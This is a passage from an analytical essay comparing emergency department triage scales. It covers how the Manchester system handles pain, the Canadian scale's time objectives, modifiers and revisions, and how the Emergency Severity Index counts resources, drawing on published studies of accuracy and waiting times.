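Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues count it as a limitation that the system ignores staffing, patient flow and the availability of other services. The designers left these factors out on purpose. The main drawback is that staff cannot decide whom to see next from the triage level alone, so someone must also take responsibility for the management decision.

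### What pain does to the ranking

Under the general pain discriminators, a recently sprained ankle is orange if the pain is severe, yellow if it is moderate and green if there is little or none. A patient with a severely painful sprain therefore has the same level as a patient with cardiac pain. If the patient with the sprain arrived first, the usual rule would put them ahead of a patient with a possible heart attack. This is odd for a system that its authors describe as "clinical risk management", since an ordinary sprain threatens neither life nor limb.

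The designers knew that using pain as a criterion would move quite a few patients up the queue. They intended this because they believed that emergency staff assessed pain poorly and undertreated it. They also pointed out that pain agitates patients and distresses the people around them.

Pain has a large effect on the middle of the scale. Gräff and colleagues analysed 355,135 visits to the Bonn department over ten years and found that "moderate pain" was the most common reason for a yellow level. Yellow patients made up 25 to 31 per cent of the total each year.

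Several researchers consider the use of pain to set triage levels a source of overtriage. In *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain*, a study of the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, nurses used pain severity to set the level for 53 per cent of patients with pain, and those patients were less severely ill than the rest. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes an app based on the Manchester system, in which patients rate their own pain. The average pain score was 6.9 among patients the app overtriaged and 4.6 among those it placed correctly. *The Impact of Pain on Triage Accuracy*, a systematic review (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Milanifard and Sedighi, 2026), also concludes that including pain leads to overtriage.

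Whether this is an error depends on what the scale should rank. A patient with severe pain but a minor illness is overtriaged by definition if only danger counts, but has a good claim to be seen early if suffering counts as harm, as it does in the Australian definition of urgency. Measures of how ill patients are do not capture how much they suffered in the waiting room. The studies show that pain moves less severely ill patients up the queue, as the designers expected, but they cannot settle whether those patients should be seen earlier.

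A more practical objection is that the nurse depends partly on what the patient reports. Mackway-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may exaggerate their pain to justify coming or to be seen sooner, and that children may deny it to avoid treatment. They recommend a "pain ruler", which combines a score with questions about what the pain stops the patient from doing. If a patient reports the maximum score but can carry on as usual, the nurse should consider what else might be affecting the score. The ruler probably helps with obvious exaggeration, but the nurse still has to judge how much pain another person feels.

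The designers have also limited the effect of pain at the bottom of the scale. *Appropriate categorisation of mild pain at triage* (Dann, Jackson and Mackway-Jones, 2005) proposed a new way to triage non-urgent patients with mild, chronic pain. The 2006 manual, citing research, then restricted the green pain discriminator to pain that began within the past seven days. Someone who has had mild back pain for months is now blue unless another discriminator applies.

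The general discriminators in the charts measure only the intensity of pain, which mostly reflects how much the patient is suffering. The specific ones use its location and character as evidence of danger. For instance, pain at the tip of the shoulder in a patient with abdominal pain often means that something is irritating the diaphragm. This distinction is important once the patient has had a painkiller. Mackway-Jones and colleagues say that staff may be able to move a patient to a lower level when the pain has eased. That is reasonable for the sprained ankle, where pain was the reason for the high priority, but riskier for unexplained abdominal pain, because the drug may relieve the symptom without treating its cause.

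Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues would take pain out of the main triage decision and handle it through separate pain-management protocols. This would suit the patient with the sprain, who needs a painkiller soon but can wait for the doctor. The Manchester manual already allows triage nurses to give pain relief, though it warns that extra tasks at triage can delay patients still waiting to be assessed. A department would need a working protocol before it removed pain from the ranking. Otherwise, patients in severe pain would be ranked lower and still have to wait for a doctor to prescribe pain relief.

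## The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale: risk levels with time objectives

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale takes its waiting times from Australia's National Triage Scale, except that it allows 15 minutes at level 2, where the Australian limit is 10. *Implementation Guidelines for The Canadian Emergency Department Triage & Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (Beveridge, Clarke and colleagues, 1998) describes the times as ideals, "not established care standards". The scale's designers chose them partly by asking what most people would want for themselves or their families, and partly by considering conditions such as cardiac arrest and severe asthma, in which early treatment improves the outcome.

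| Level | Name | Time to physician | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resuscitation | Immediate | Threat to life or limb that needs aggressive treatment at once |
| 2 | Emergent | 15 minutes | Potential threat to life, limb or function |
| 3 | Urgent | 30 minutes | Could progress to a serious problem, or causes significant discomfort |
| 4 | Less urgent | 60 minutes | Some distress, or some potential for deterioration or complications |
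| 5 | Non-urgent | 120 minutes | Minor or chronic problem whose treatment could wait |

Beveridge and colleagues worked backwards from diagnoses to decide which patients belong at each level. They took "sentinel" diagnoses, which doctors record when a patient leaves the department or the hospital, and linked them to how patients with those conditions usually look on arrival. For instance, patients having a heart attack often describe pressure or squeezing in the chest, with sweating or nausea, so the scale puts that kind of chest pain at level 2.

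The triage nurse sees only the presentation, so the level depends on how likely a serious diagnosis is. Beveridge and colleagues say that symptom severity, age and medical history all change the probability of a sentinel diagnosis. This is why head injury, asthma and chest pain each appear at several levels. Risk was therefore part of the scale from the start, although the time objectives attracted more attention.

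The physician's arrival is also only a rough marker of when care begins. A patient with acid in the eye is at level 2, but first needs about 15 minutes of rinsing, which a nurse can start without a doctor. Beveridge and colleagues accept a later physician assessment in cases like this because their concern is access to appropriate care.

Because no department can see everyone on time, each level also has a target for its "fractile response", the share of patients whom a physician sees within the level's time. Beveridge and colleagues give targets of 95 per cent for level 2 and 80 per cent for level 5. *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines* (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, 2016) gives the original range as 80 to 95 per cent. The level 5 target allows one patient in five to wait more than two hours, and the 1998 guidelines accept that some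 may occasionally wait more than six. Like the Australian on-time figures, a fractile response does not measure how late the late patients are, and Beveridge and colleagues note that it does not show whether any one patient's delay was reasonable.

### Moving up a level after a long wait

Under the 1998 Canadian guidelines, staff should move patients to a more urgent level once they have waited past their time limit, so someone at level 5 who has waited two hours advances to level 4. Neither the Australian nor the Manchester scale gives patients a more urgent level merely because they have waited too long.

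Beveridge and colleagues give two reasons. One is to prevent "unfair or unsafe 'bumping'", in which new arrivals with more urgent levels keep overtaking the same patient. The other is that the original level may have been wrong, since the guidelines do not always separate levels 3, 4 and 5 accurately, or may be out of date, since a patient's condition can change in the waiting room. A long wait leaves a patient whom the nurse placed too low without care for longer, although the wait itself is not evidence of serious illness.

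Beveridge and colleagues do not say whether the waiting time restarts when a patient moves up a level. If it doesn't, a patient who reaches level 4 after two hours has already exceeded the limits for levels 4, 3 and 2, and might move straight to the top. If it restarts each time, a patient with a sore throat would reach level 2 after three and a half hours. They probably meant patients to move up only one level, since their only example is the move from level 5 to level 4.

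The rule also treats all patients at the same level alike. After two hours, a patient with a sore throat and one with mild abdominal pain both move up, although the patient with abdominal pain is more likely to have a condition that gets worse. Queueing theorists have modeled priorities that grow with waiting time, including at different rates for different groups, but the Canadian guidelines use no such formula.

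Beveridge and colleagues keep the initial level for administrative purposes, because if staff overwrote it, a department with long waits would appear to have sicker patients. *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale Implementation Guidelines* (Murray, Bullard and Grafstein, 2004) is stricter, fixing the initial level permanently and having the nurse record a separate "reassessment acuity level". The order of the queue may then change if the patient has become more acutely ill, so a long wait leads to reassessment but does not automatically move the patient up.

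The intervals for reassessment match the original time limits. Level 1 patients should get continuous care, and a nurse should check level 2 patients every 15 minutes, level 3 patients every 30 minutes, and so on. Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, tells its nurses that looking at the patient or asking how they feel may be enough for a check, unless an earlier measurement was abnormal or the patient seems worse.

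### From times to complaints and modifiers

Murray and colleagues had a larger objection to the time objectives. They report that the emphasis on them led to some patients being assigned levels that were too urgent and others levels that were not urgent enough. Nurses sometimes chose a level because the department could meet its time objective. Public reporting gives Australian hospitals a similar incentive, but in Canada the working group responsible for the scale says that the incentive affected triage. The group gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

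The short list of complaints in the original guidelines was another source of error. If a patient's problem was not on the list, the nurse had to compare it with problems that were, and two nurses could easily make different comparisons. Murray and colleagues wanted to move away from prescribed times and make the choice of level more objective.

Under the revised method, the nurse first selects the patient's complaint from a national list, which had 165 complaints in 17 groups. The complaint sets a minimum level. The nurse then applies modifiers, which are findings that set the level for that complaint. First-order modifiers apply to most complaints and cover vital signs, pain and the mechanism of injury. Second-order modifiers apply only to particular complaints. If several modifiers apply, the most urgent one determines the level, much as the most urgent feature does in Australia.

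The pain modifier is based on the location and history of pain as well as its intensity. Murray and colleagues distinguish central pain, which seems to come from an organ or from inside the head, chest or abdomen, from peripheral pain in the skin, muscles or bones. They also separate new pain from a familiar, long-standing problem.

| Pain score | Central, acute | Central, chronic | Peripheral, acute | Peripheral, chronic |
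|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, 8–10 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Moderate, 4–7 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Mild, 0–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

Suppose a man arrives with abdominal pain that began this morning. He scores it 6 out of 10, and his vital signs are normal. The pain is central, acute and moderate, which puts him at level 3. If he scored it 8, he would be at level 2. If he had had the same pain every few months for years, a score of 6 would put him at level 4.

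Other findings can override the patient's pain score. A temperature of 38.8°C makes no difference if he looks well, because that combination indicates only level 4. If he is taking steroids, which can weaken the immune system, the same temperature puts him at level 2. So does being pale with an unexplained fast pulse. If he has cool skin, a weak pulse and other signs of shock, he is at level 1, however little pain he reports. If the pain began when he fell more than six metres, the fall alone puts him at level 2.

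This treatment of pain avoids an odd result of the Manchester system, which gives a severely painful sprain the same priority as cardiac chest pain. In Canada, a sprain reaches level 3 at most for pain alone, because the pain is peripheral, whereas chest pain with cardiac features is level 2. Pain still shortens the wait, but severe pain raises priority more when its location might indicate danger.

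Second-order modifiers cover risks that the general measures can miss. A patient whose chest pain does not seem cardiac is still level 2 if the pain is "ripping" or "tearing", because it may come from a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Mental health complaints depend mainly on second-order modifiers, since a patient with a normal pulse may still be at high risk of suicide.

Fixed thresholds make nurses' decisions more uniform, but patients who fall just short of one can still be ranked too low. The 69-year-old man in the Australian training kit, who was taking immune-suppressing drugs and had a temperature of 38.1 degrees, would have fallen just short of the 38.5-degree threshold in the 2004 Canadian table. Southern Health now counts 38 degrees as a fever in adults and 37.5 in frail older patients or where infection is possible, and places patients with weakened immune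 systems and signs of infection at level 2. He would probably be placed at level 2 today because the threshold is lower.

The choice of complaint can also affect the triage level. Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), a guide used in Manitoba, instructs the person doing triage to select whichever suitable complaint allows the most urgent level. The Manchester designers instead tried to write their charts so that the choice would make little difference. The Manitoba instruction is simpler to follow and errs towards overtriage.

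### Times that busy departments cannot meet

By 2016, administrators and clinicians were asking the working group to lengthen the time objectives because very few hospitals could meet them. Bullard and colleagues left all five unchanged. They argue that the objectives exist to put patients in the right order, so departments missing them is not a reason to change them.

Emergency departments miss the time objectives, often by a wide margin. Shum and Salehi (2018), in *Are wait times to physician initial assessment (PIA) meeting the CTAS recommendations?*, found that fewer than half of the patients in levels 1 to 4 saw a physician within the recommended time at Michael Garron Hospital in Toronto, which had 65,208 emergency visits in 2015. El-Baba, Ramos and colleagues (2020), in *Physician Initial Assessment Times Based on CTAS Scores*, also found low overall compliance at four community departments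 in 2016 and 2017, and they question whether the current times are useful.

*Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale* (Elkum, Barrett and Al-Omran, 2011) provides a more detailed breakdown, based on a sample of 1,206 patient charts from late 2004 and early 2005 at a hospital in Saudi Arabia.

| Level | Patients | Recommended maximum | Mean wait from registration | Seen on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
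| 1 | 2 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 60% |
| 3 | 284 | 30 minutes | 61 minutes | 36% |
| 4 | 721 | 60 minutes | 84 minutes | 61% |
| 5 | 194 | 120 minutes | 79 minutes | 83% |

The first two rows cover only seven patients, so their percentages mean little. Elkum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the poor result at level 3, including lack of space, language and bias. Another, simpler explanation is that the limit quadruples from level 3 to level 5, while mean waits at levels 3 to 5 differed by less than half an hour. Much of the difference in punctuality therefore reflects the limits.

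The 83 per cent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is very unlikely to include the 80 or so of the 194 level 5 patients who left without seeing a physician.

Waits do not always follow the order of the levels in Canada either. In Newfoundland and Labrador, level 4 patients typically had the longest average wait for a physician, followed by level 5 patients, according to *Emergency department wait time in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada*. The study also cites 2016 and 2017 figures from Ontario, where level 3 patients waited longest, followed by level 2 patients. One plausible reason is that many less urgent patients do not need a bed. When admitted patients occupy the beds, a doctor can still see a patient with a sore throat in a side room, but a level 3 patient who has to lie down may have to wait for a bed.

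Bullard and colleagues propose to stop judging departments by fractile responses, because busy departments cannot reach the original percentages. They would instead use benchmarks for all patients together, under which half should see a physician within one hour and 90% within three hours. Departments could compare their results with their own earlier figures and with those of similar hospitals. *Temporal trends in emergency department volumes and crowding metrics*, a study of a western Canadian province, already uses these benchmarks.

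Like New Zealand's six-hour target, these benchmarks remove one incentive to misjudge levels but do not show which patients waited. Bullard and colleagues add that level 1 patients need immediate care and that sick patients at levels 2 and 3 should be seen as soon as possible. "As soon as possible" is much harder to check than a 15-minute limit.

The physicians' association that set the benchmarks also uses the levels to recommend a median length for the whole visit, which is four hours for discharged patients at levels 1 to 3 and two hours for those at levels 4 and 5. Here the level serves as a rough measure of resource need. Murray and colleagues cite research in which the level also predicted hospital admission, length of stay and the use of diagnostic tests. A scale can evidently predict workload quite well even when the nurse doesn't estimate it.

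### High risk and high acuity

Bullard and colleagues describe the five levels and their modifiers as "highly sensitive but not specific". A sensitive test misses few of the people who have a condition, while a specific one rarely flags people who don't. The Canadian levels are therefore meant to catch nearly everyone who might be in danger, even if this gives many patients a short time limit that they turn out not to need. Bullard and colleagues say that many patients at levels 2 and 3 will come to no harm if they wait longer than 15 or 30 minutes.

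But nobody knows at triage which patients those are. Bullard and colleagues cite an American study in which 6.3 per cent of emergency patients had a discharge diagnosis that a primary care doctor could have treated. The complaints they arrived with were the same as those in 88 per cent of all visits. Bullard and colleagues use this result to argue against turning patients away because of their triage level, but it also explains why a scale based on complaints has to include so many patients.

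Since a level 2 patient may or may not be in immediate danger, Bullard and colleagues distinguish high risk from high acuity. They describe a patient who was in a serious crash but is stable on arrival. The crash alone puts the patient at level 2 if, for example, it threw the patient from the vehicle or someone else in the same compartment died. Yet they say this patient should not displace patients at lower levels who are in more distress. Staff should place the patient in an internal waiting room or close to their line of sight, and watch for deterioration until a physician is free.

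"High acuity" here means being seriously ill or in distress now, so a patient can be assigned an urgent level without having high acuity. The crash victim is level 2 because of what might be wrong, while a level 3 patient with a displaced fracture is already in pain that a doctor can relieve.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty stable crash victims is bleeding internally. If a department always treats level 2 before level 3, all fifty go ahead of the patients with displaced fractures, and 49 of them gain almost nothing. If a nurse instead watches the fifty closely and calls a doctor as soon as one gets worse, the bleeding patient can still get help early, and the other 49 don't delay anyone. The possible severity is the same in both cases, but observation reduces the likely harm from waiting.

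This works only if deterioration is visible in time and someone is there to see it. The second condition is hard to meet in a crowded department. *Evaluating the effect of emergency department crowding on triage destination* found that 25 per cent of level 2 patients with chest pain or shortness of breath went to an area without monitoring when the department was crowded, compared with 16 per cent when it was not. Average waits for a physician also rose from 76 to 107 minutes. Patients are therefore more likely to wait unmonitored when waits are longest. *Emergency department overcrowding* (Li, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowding in Canada continues to worsen.

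Like observation, a quick test or an early alert to specialists can help show which level 2 patients cannot wait for the rest of their care. Bullard and colleagues want every patient whose chest pain has cardiac features to have an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and a physician to review it within 15 minutes. This can reveal a major heart attack without a full examination of every such patient. For a stable patient with signs of a stroke, staff can alert the stroke team or send the patient directly for a scan.

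None of this appears in the level. The crash victim and the patient with cardiac chest pain are both level 2, so a physician who looks only at the number cannot tell that one can safely wait under observation while the other needs a test now. As in Manchester, someone must also decide how to manage the queue. The CTAS National Advisory Committee, which reviews the scale, says that a department over capacity should see "the sickest and highest risk patients" first, but this wording does not specify whether a very sick patient goes before one who is only at high risk.

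### Risk that comes from waiting

The 2016 revision also introduced a frailty modifier, which lets nurses raise a patient from level 4 or 5 to level 3. It applies to patients who depend completely on others for personal care, use a wheelchair, or have a cognitive impairment that limits their awareness of their surroundings or time. It also covers people late in a terminal illness, people with signs of wasting and general weakness, and anyone over 80 who is not obviously robust.

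Some of these patients have come with a minor problem. Bullard and colleagues argue that waiting may harm them, because dehydration, untreated pain, fatigue and immobility can bring on delirium, a sudden state of confusion, in someone with dementia or several illnesses. The modifier therefore measures how well a patient can tolerate waiting, which the complaint and vital signs may not show. It would also place a patient dying of cancer at level 3 or higher, even if treatment could not prolong life.

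In the same revision, Bullard and colleagues made one fever rule less cautious. The rule had put children aged 3 to 36 months with a temperature above 38.5°C at level 2 if they looked unwell and at level 3 if they looked well. The revision limited it to children aged 3 to 18 months, because vaccination had greatly reduced serious infections. By 2016, a two-year-old with the same fever and appearance was less likely to have a dangerous infection than before.

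The Canadian associations of emergency physicians and emergency nurses, which now own the scale jointly, published another revision in 2025. The *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report (2025-2026)* (2026), from the physicians' association (CAEP), calls it the most substantial modernisation in over a decade. Thousands of triage nurses have completed or begun the new training, and the committee is planning the next version.

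According to Southern Health's instructions to nurses, the update to the scale added no new complaints and kept the frailty modifier. Nurses may override the level when a patient's pain score does not match their own assessment. They may lower it by only one step, but may raise it as far as they think necessary if they suspect a threat to life or limb. The 1998 guidelines applied the same principle more strictly, encouraging nurses to use their instincts to raise a patient's level but never to lower it when the facts suggested a problem.

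## The Emergency Severity Index: severity first, then resource need

Nurses who use the Emergency Severity Index first look for danger, to identify patients for levels 1 and 2. Unlike Canadian nurses, they then estimate resource need directly for every patient who seems stable, and assign level 3, 4 or 5 by how many kinds of test and treatment the patient will probably need.

### Four decisions

The current version of the index, version 5, came out in 2023. The nurse makes up to four decisions in a fixed order and can stop early for the sickest patients.

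The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. If so, the patient is at level 1. Examples from the Emergency Nurses Association include putting in a breathing tube, giving an electric shock to correct the heart's rhythm, transfusing blood and injecting adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Diagnostic tests do not count, so needing an urgent brain scan does not put a stroke patient at level 1. The likely outcome of the visit does not affect this decision either. A patient who is unconscious from low blood sugar is at level 1, even if a glucose injection will soon make them well enough to go home.

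If the patient does not need such an intervention, the nurse considers whether the situation is high-risk and, if so, assigns level 2. High-risk patients include those who could easily deteriorate and those whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs time-sensitive treatment. New confusion, lethargy or disorientation also qualifies a patient for level 2. Typical cases are chest pain that may come from the heart, a fever in someone having chemotherapy, and a patient who is actively suicidal. A health worker with a needle-stick injury is also assigned level 2 because preventive drugs have to start early, even though the worker feels well and will probably stay well. Level 2 therefore reflects urgency as well as severity, despite the index's name.

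Severe pain can also justify level 2, but a score of 7 or more out of 10 means only that the nurse should consider it. The association puts severe pain from a kidney stone, cancer or a sickle cell crisis at level 2. A patient with an injured limb and a score of 10 can wait if the nerves and blood supply are intact. The nurse should offer ice, elevation and, where standing orders allow, painkillers. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (2005), the US government's handbook for the previous version, puts a sprained ankle with a pain score of 8 at level 4. The same ankle would be at the second level in the Manchester system and at level 3 in Canada.

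The nurse estimates how many types of resource each remaining patient will need before a clinician can decide whether to discharge, admit or transfer them. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3.

Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if any are outside the limits, which for adults means a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92 per cent. In one of the association's examples, a 28-year-old woman has abdominal pain and had her last period eight weeks ago. She would be at level 3, but her pulse is 120, her breathing rate is 22 and her blood pressure is 92/50. The nurse should raise her to level 2, because she may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb). The vital signs can reveal a danger that the nurse missed earlier.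 In this case, a nurse who suspected the problem from the woman's history could already have chosen level 2, since a possible ectopic pregnancy is on the list of high-risk situations.

When a level 3 patient's vital signs cross a limit, the nurse decides whether to move the patient up to level 2. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102 stays at level 3 because her other readings are normal. In the first version of the index, any adult at level 3 with a pulse above 90 moved up automatically. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, this produced too many false alarms, so the designers raised the limit to 100 and left the decision to the nurse.

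Version 5 calls for a full set of vital signs for every patient not at level 1 or 2. Version 4 required them only for patients likely to need two or more resources, though it called them prudent for anyone returning to the waiting room. Under the older rule, a nurse who underestimated how many resources a patient needed might also have skipped the measurements that would have revealed the mistake.

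### What counts as a resource

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of blood or urine | History, physical examination, tests done at the bedside |
| Electrocardiogram, X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, angiography | |
| Fluids through a drip | A drip line put in but not running |
| Drugs by injection, drip or nebuliser | Drugs by mouth, tetanus vaccination, repeat prescriptions |
| A specialist's opinion | A phone call to the patient's own doctor |
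| A simple procedure, such as stitches (one), or a complex one, such as a procedure under sedation (two) | Simple dressings, crutches, splints, slings |

The nurse counts types of resource, not individual tests. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. The nurse can stop counting at two, because a longer list would not change the level.

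The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality explains that a resource usually takes significant staff time or involves people from outside the department, so it tends to lengthen the visit. Splints do not count as resources, although fitting one can take a good deal of work. If they did, a sprained ankle would need two resources, an X-ray and a splint, and would move from level 4 to level 3. Many departments do not send level 3 patients to their fast track, the area for simple cases, where a sprained ankle belongs. The agency warns that the levels do not measure nurses' total workload.

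The Emergency Nurses Association illustrates levels 3 to 5 with six patients, all of whom have normal vital signs.

| Level | Patient | Expected care | Resource types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Healthy 3-year-old with ear pain | Examination, prescription | None |
| 5 | 42-year-old without symptoms who has lost an inhaler | Examination, prescription | None |
| 4 | Healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat | Examination, throat culture, prescription | One |
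| 4 | Healthy 29-year-old with painful urination | Examination, urine tests, prescription | One |
| 3 | 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen since morning | Examination, laboratory tests, drip, CT scan, perhaps a surgeon's opinion | Two or more |
| 3 | 45-year-old with a painful, swollen leg after a 12-hour car journey | Examination, laboratory tests, scan of the leg's blood vessels | Two or more |

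The 22-year-old may have appendicitis, and the 45-year-old may have a blood clot that could travel to the lungs. Neither diagnosis is part of the triage decision. But doctors order these tests to check for dangerous conditions like these, so the number of tests gives some indication of how much danger a patient is in.

### Two reasons for counting

That is one of the two reasons for counting resources. The other is that resource need is a proxy for complexity among stable patients, and Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, who designed the index, thought counting resources would make triage more accurate. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, patients who need two or more resources are admitted to hospital and die at higher rates than those who need fewer.

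The other reason is to direct patients to the right treatment area. Many hospitals send everyone at levels 4 and 5 to a fast track or an urgent care area, where nurse practitioners or physician assistants can treat them. This leaves the beds and monitors in the main department for patients who need them.

Under the index, patients who are expected to need more resources get a more urgent level. If a department has only one queue, a stable patient who needs a blood test and a scan goes ahead of one who needs only an X-ray. Treating the quickest cases first would reverse the order of levels 3 to 5.

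In departments with separate treatment areas, levels 3 to 5 mainly determine where patients go, rather than their place in the queue. A patient with a sore throat may see a clinician in the fast track long before a level 3 patient gets a bed. The agency adds that staff can sometimes "work in" a level 5 patient for a quick examination even when the department is full.

The two reasons can conflict, because complexity is a reason to see a patient sooner if it signals hidden danger, but not if it only helps staff choose the right room. The index's treatment of splints suggests that its designers gave priority to choosing the right room when the two conflicted.

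### Why the index has no waiting times

The agency says the other three scales assume that triage should determine how long a patient can wait. Wuerz and Eitel wanted nurses to ask who should be seen first and what each patient would need. Each hospital sets its own policy on how soon a doctor must see patients at each level.

A further reason, which the agency does not give, is that the number of tests a patient needs does not determine how long the patient can safely wait. Someone who needs a blood test and an ultrasound scan might be safe for ten minutes or for ten hours. A hospital could set a time limit for level 3, but it would have to base the limit on something other than the number of tests.

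The agency does, however, offer advice on waiting times. It says level 2 patients should ideally reach a treatment area within 10 minutes, and that patients at levels 4 and 5 can safely wait several hours. Some accounts of the index give much shorter limits for levels 4 and 5. Da Silva, Emi and colleagues' study of a hospital outpatient unit in São Paulo, *Emergency Severity Index* (2017), gives 15 minutes for levels 2 and 3 and 30 minutes for levels 4 and 5.

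Because the index has no time limits, hospitals cannot misuse it to meet a target, but patients at the least urgent levels have no safeguard against being overtaken indefinitely. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to change a waiting patient's level only if their condition changes, and then only to a more urgent one. A level 4 patient whose condition is unchanged after five hours therefore stays at level 4, but would have moved up under the 1998 Canadian guidelines.

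### Free beds and the definition of level 2

Like their Canadian colleagues, some American nurses let conditions in the department influence the level they assigned, even though they had no time objectives to meet. The Emergency Nurses Association says that in crowded departments they tended to choose levels according to capacity and free beds, and it partly blames the wording of the index.

In version 4, a short form of the second decision was whether the patient "shouldn't wait". A note described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". The designers meant this as a thought experiment about how worried the nurse was. But a nurse in a full department could wrongly conclude that because the patient would have to wait, the patient could not be at level 2.

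In version 5, the association removed two questions from the second decision. It does not quote them, but the phrases "shouldn't wait" and "last open bed" appear in the old handbook and not in the new one. The association now accepts that some level 2 patients will have to wait for a bed, although they should not. A nurse can therefore record that a patient needs a bed immediately even when none is free. This matches the Australian instruction to ignore how busy the department is. The association gives no figures on how often the old questions led nurses to misjudge level 2, or on whether the new wording has helped.

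### Does resource need depend on the hospital?

The Emergency Nurses Association states that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department, whatever the type or location of the hospital. According to a footnote in its own table, however, the 19-year-old with a sore throat needs no resources and is at level 5 in a department that does not routinely take throat cultures, because doctors there treat such patients on the basis of the history and examination.

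Version 4 had the same tension. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality told nurses to predict what any emergency department would do, but also to consider "the routine practice in the particular ED". The agency mentioned the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding which ankle injuries need an X-ray. Hospitals that use the rules at triage may order fewer X-rays, and a sprained ankle needs no resources without an X-ray.

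The agency expects such differences to affect the level only rarely, and a move between levels 4 and 5 usually does little harm because both groups go to the fast track. A move between levels 3 and 4 matters more. Suppose a vomiting patient needs a blood test and a drug for nausea. The patient is at level 3 if the hospital gives the drug by injection, which counts as a second resource, but at level 4 if it gives a tablet. Similarly, a department that buys a bedside machine to replace a laboratory test can move patients to a less urgent level even though their condition is the same.

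The association's claim makes more sense as advice to nurses than as a description of hospitals. Two nurses in the same department should agree more often if they predict the normal care for a complaint rather than the habits of the doctor on duty. But levels 3 to 5 still depend partly on local practice, so comparisons between hospitals call for caution.

### How well nurses predict resources

Wuerz, Milne and colleagues (2000) published the first evidence on the index in *Reliability and validity of a new five-level triage instrument*. They studied 493 triage encounters with adults who arrived at two urban hospitals over 100 hours. A research nurse applied the index while the triage nurse used the hospital's usual three-level scale. An investigator then chose a level from the written triage note alone, without knowing the research nurse's choice. The investigator and research nurse chose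 the same level in 77 per cent of cases and differed by one level in another 22 per cent. Patients at more urgent levels used more resources and were more likely to be admitted.

Wuerz and colleagues concluded that the index was valid because it separated patients by resource use and hospital admission. For levels 3 to 5 this reasoning is partly circular, since nurses chose those levels by predicting resource use. The result shows that the nurses' predictions were informative, but not that patients who need more tests should go first.

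In a later study, *The Emergency Severity Index (version 3)*, Tanabe, Gimbel and colleagues (2004) measured the prediction more directly by reviewing the records of 403 patients at a large academic hospital.

| Level | Average resources used | Average time in the department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 195 minutes |
| 2 | 3.89 | 255 minutes |
| 3 | 3.3 | 304 minutes |
| 4 | 1.2 | 193 minutes |
| 5 | 0.2 | 98 minutes |

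Average resource use at levels 4 and 5 is close to the one and zero resources that define them. The largest gap is between levels 3 and 4, so the resource count separates simple cases from complicated ones quite well. Patients at levels 2 and 3 used similar amounts, which fits the scale's design because those levels are meant to differ in how much danger the patient is in.

Level 1 patients used the most resources but left the emergency department sooner than level 3 patients, probably because hospitals move the critically ill to intensive care quickly. Resource need is therefore a poor guide to how long a patient will stay in the department.

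Group averages can also look accurate when many individual predictions are wrong. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports a study of seven emergency departments in which nurses correctly predicted how many resources patients would need 70 per cent of the time. In São Paulo, da Silva and colleagues found a similar figure, 65 per cent, in the records of 538 patients.

| Nurse's prediction | Used none | Used one | Used two or more |
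|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 patients) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One (145 patients) | 80 | 56 | 9 |
| Two or more (388 patients) | 31 | 70 | 287 |

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a nurse who predicted two or more resources for every patient would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The researchers reported a kappa of only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When nurses predicted exactly one resource, they were right for fewer than four patients in ten. Their experience made no significant difference.

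But some of these errors matter more than others. If a hospital sends levels 4 and 5 to the same area, nurses mainly need to predict whether a patient will need at least two resources. The São Paulo nurses got this right about 80 per cent of the time, and nearly all their errors were overpredictions, which are safer for the patient concerned. However, the hospital had adapted its list of resources, for example by leaving out most injected drugs and counting dressings, so the results may not apply to the standard index.

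Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, cite research showing that the triage level influences how many resources physicians use. If a doctor orders more tests after seeing a level 3 on the chart, the nurse's prediction will look more accurate than it was.

The standard list also seems to fit some patients badly. *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale* (2026) covers children's mental health visits at hospitals that used the index. Children at level 3 did not use significantly more resources than those at level 4 by the standard list, but they used about four times as many by a broader definition. The standard list consists mostly of tests, drugs and procedures, and apparently leaves out much of the work of a mental health visit.

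### The crowding of level 3

Level 3 has no upper limit on resources, and blood tests plus one scan are enough to place a patient there. Doctors order both for many common complaints. Level 3 therefore ranges from patients who need two quick tests to those who need a whole afternoon of investigation.

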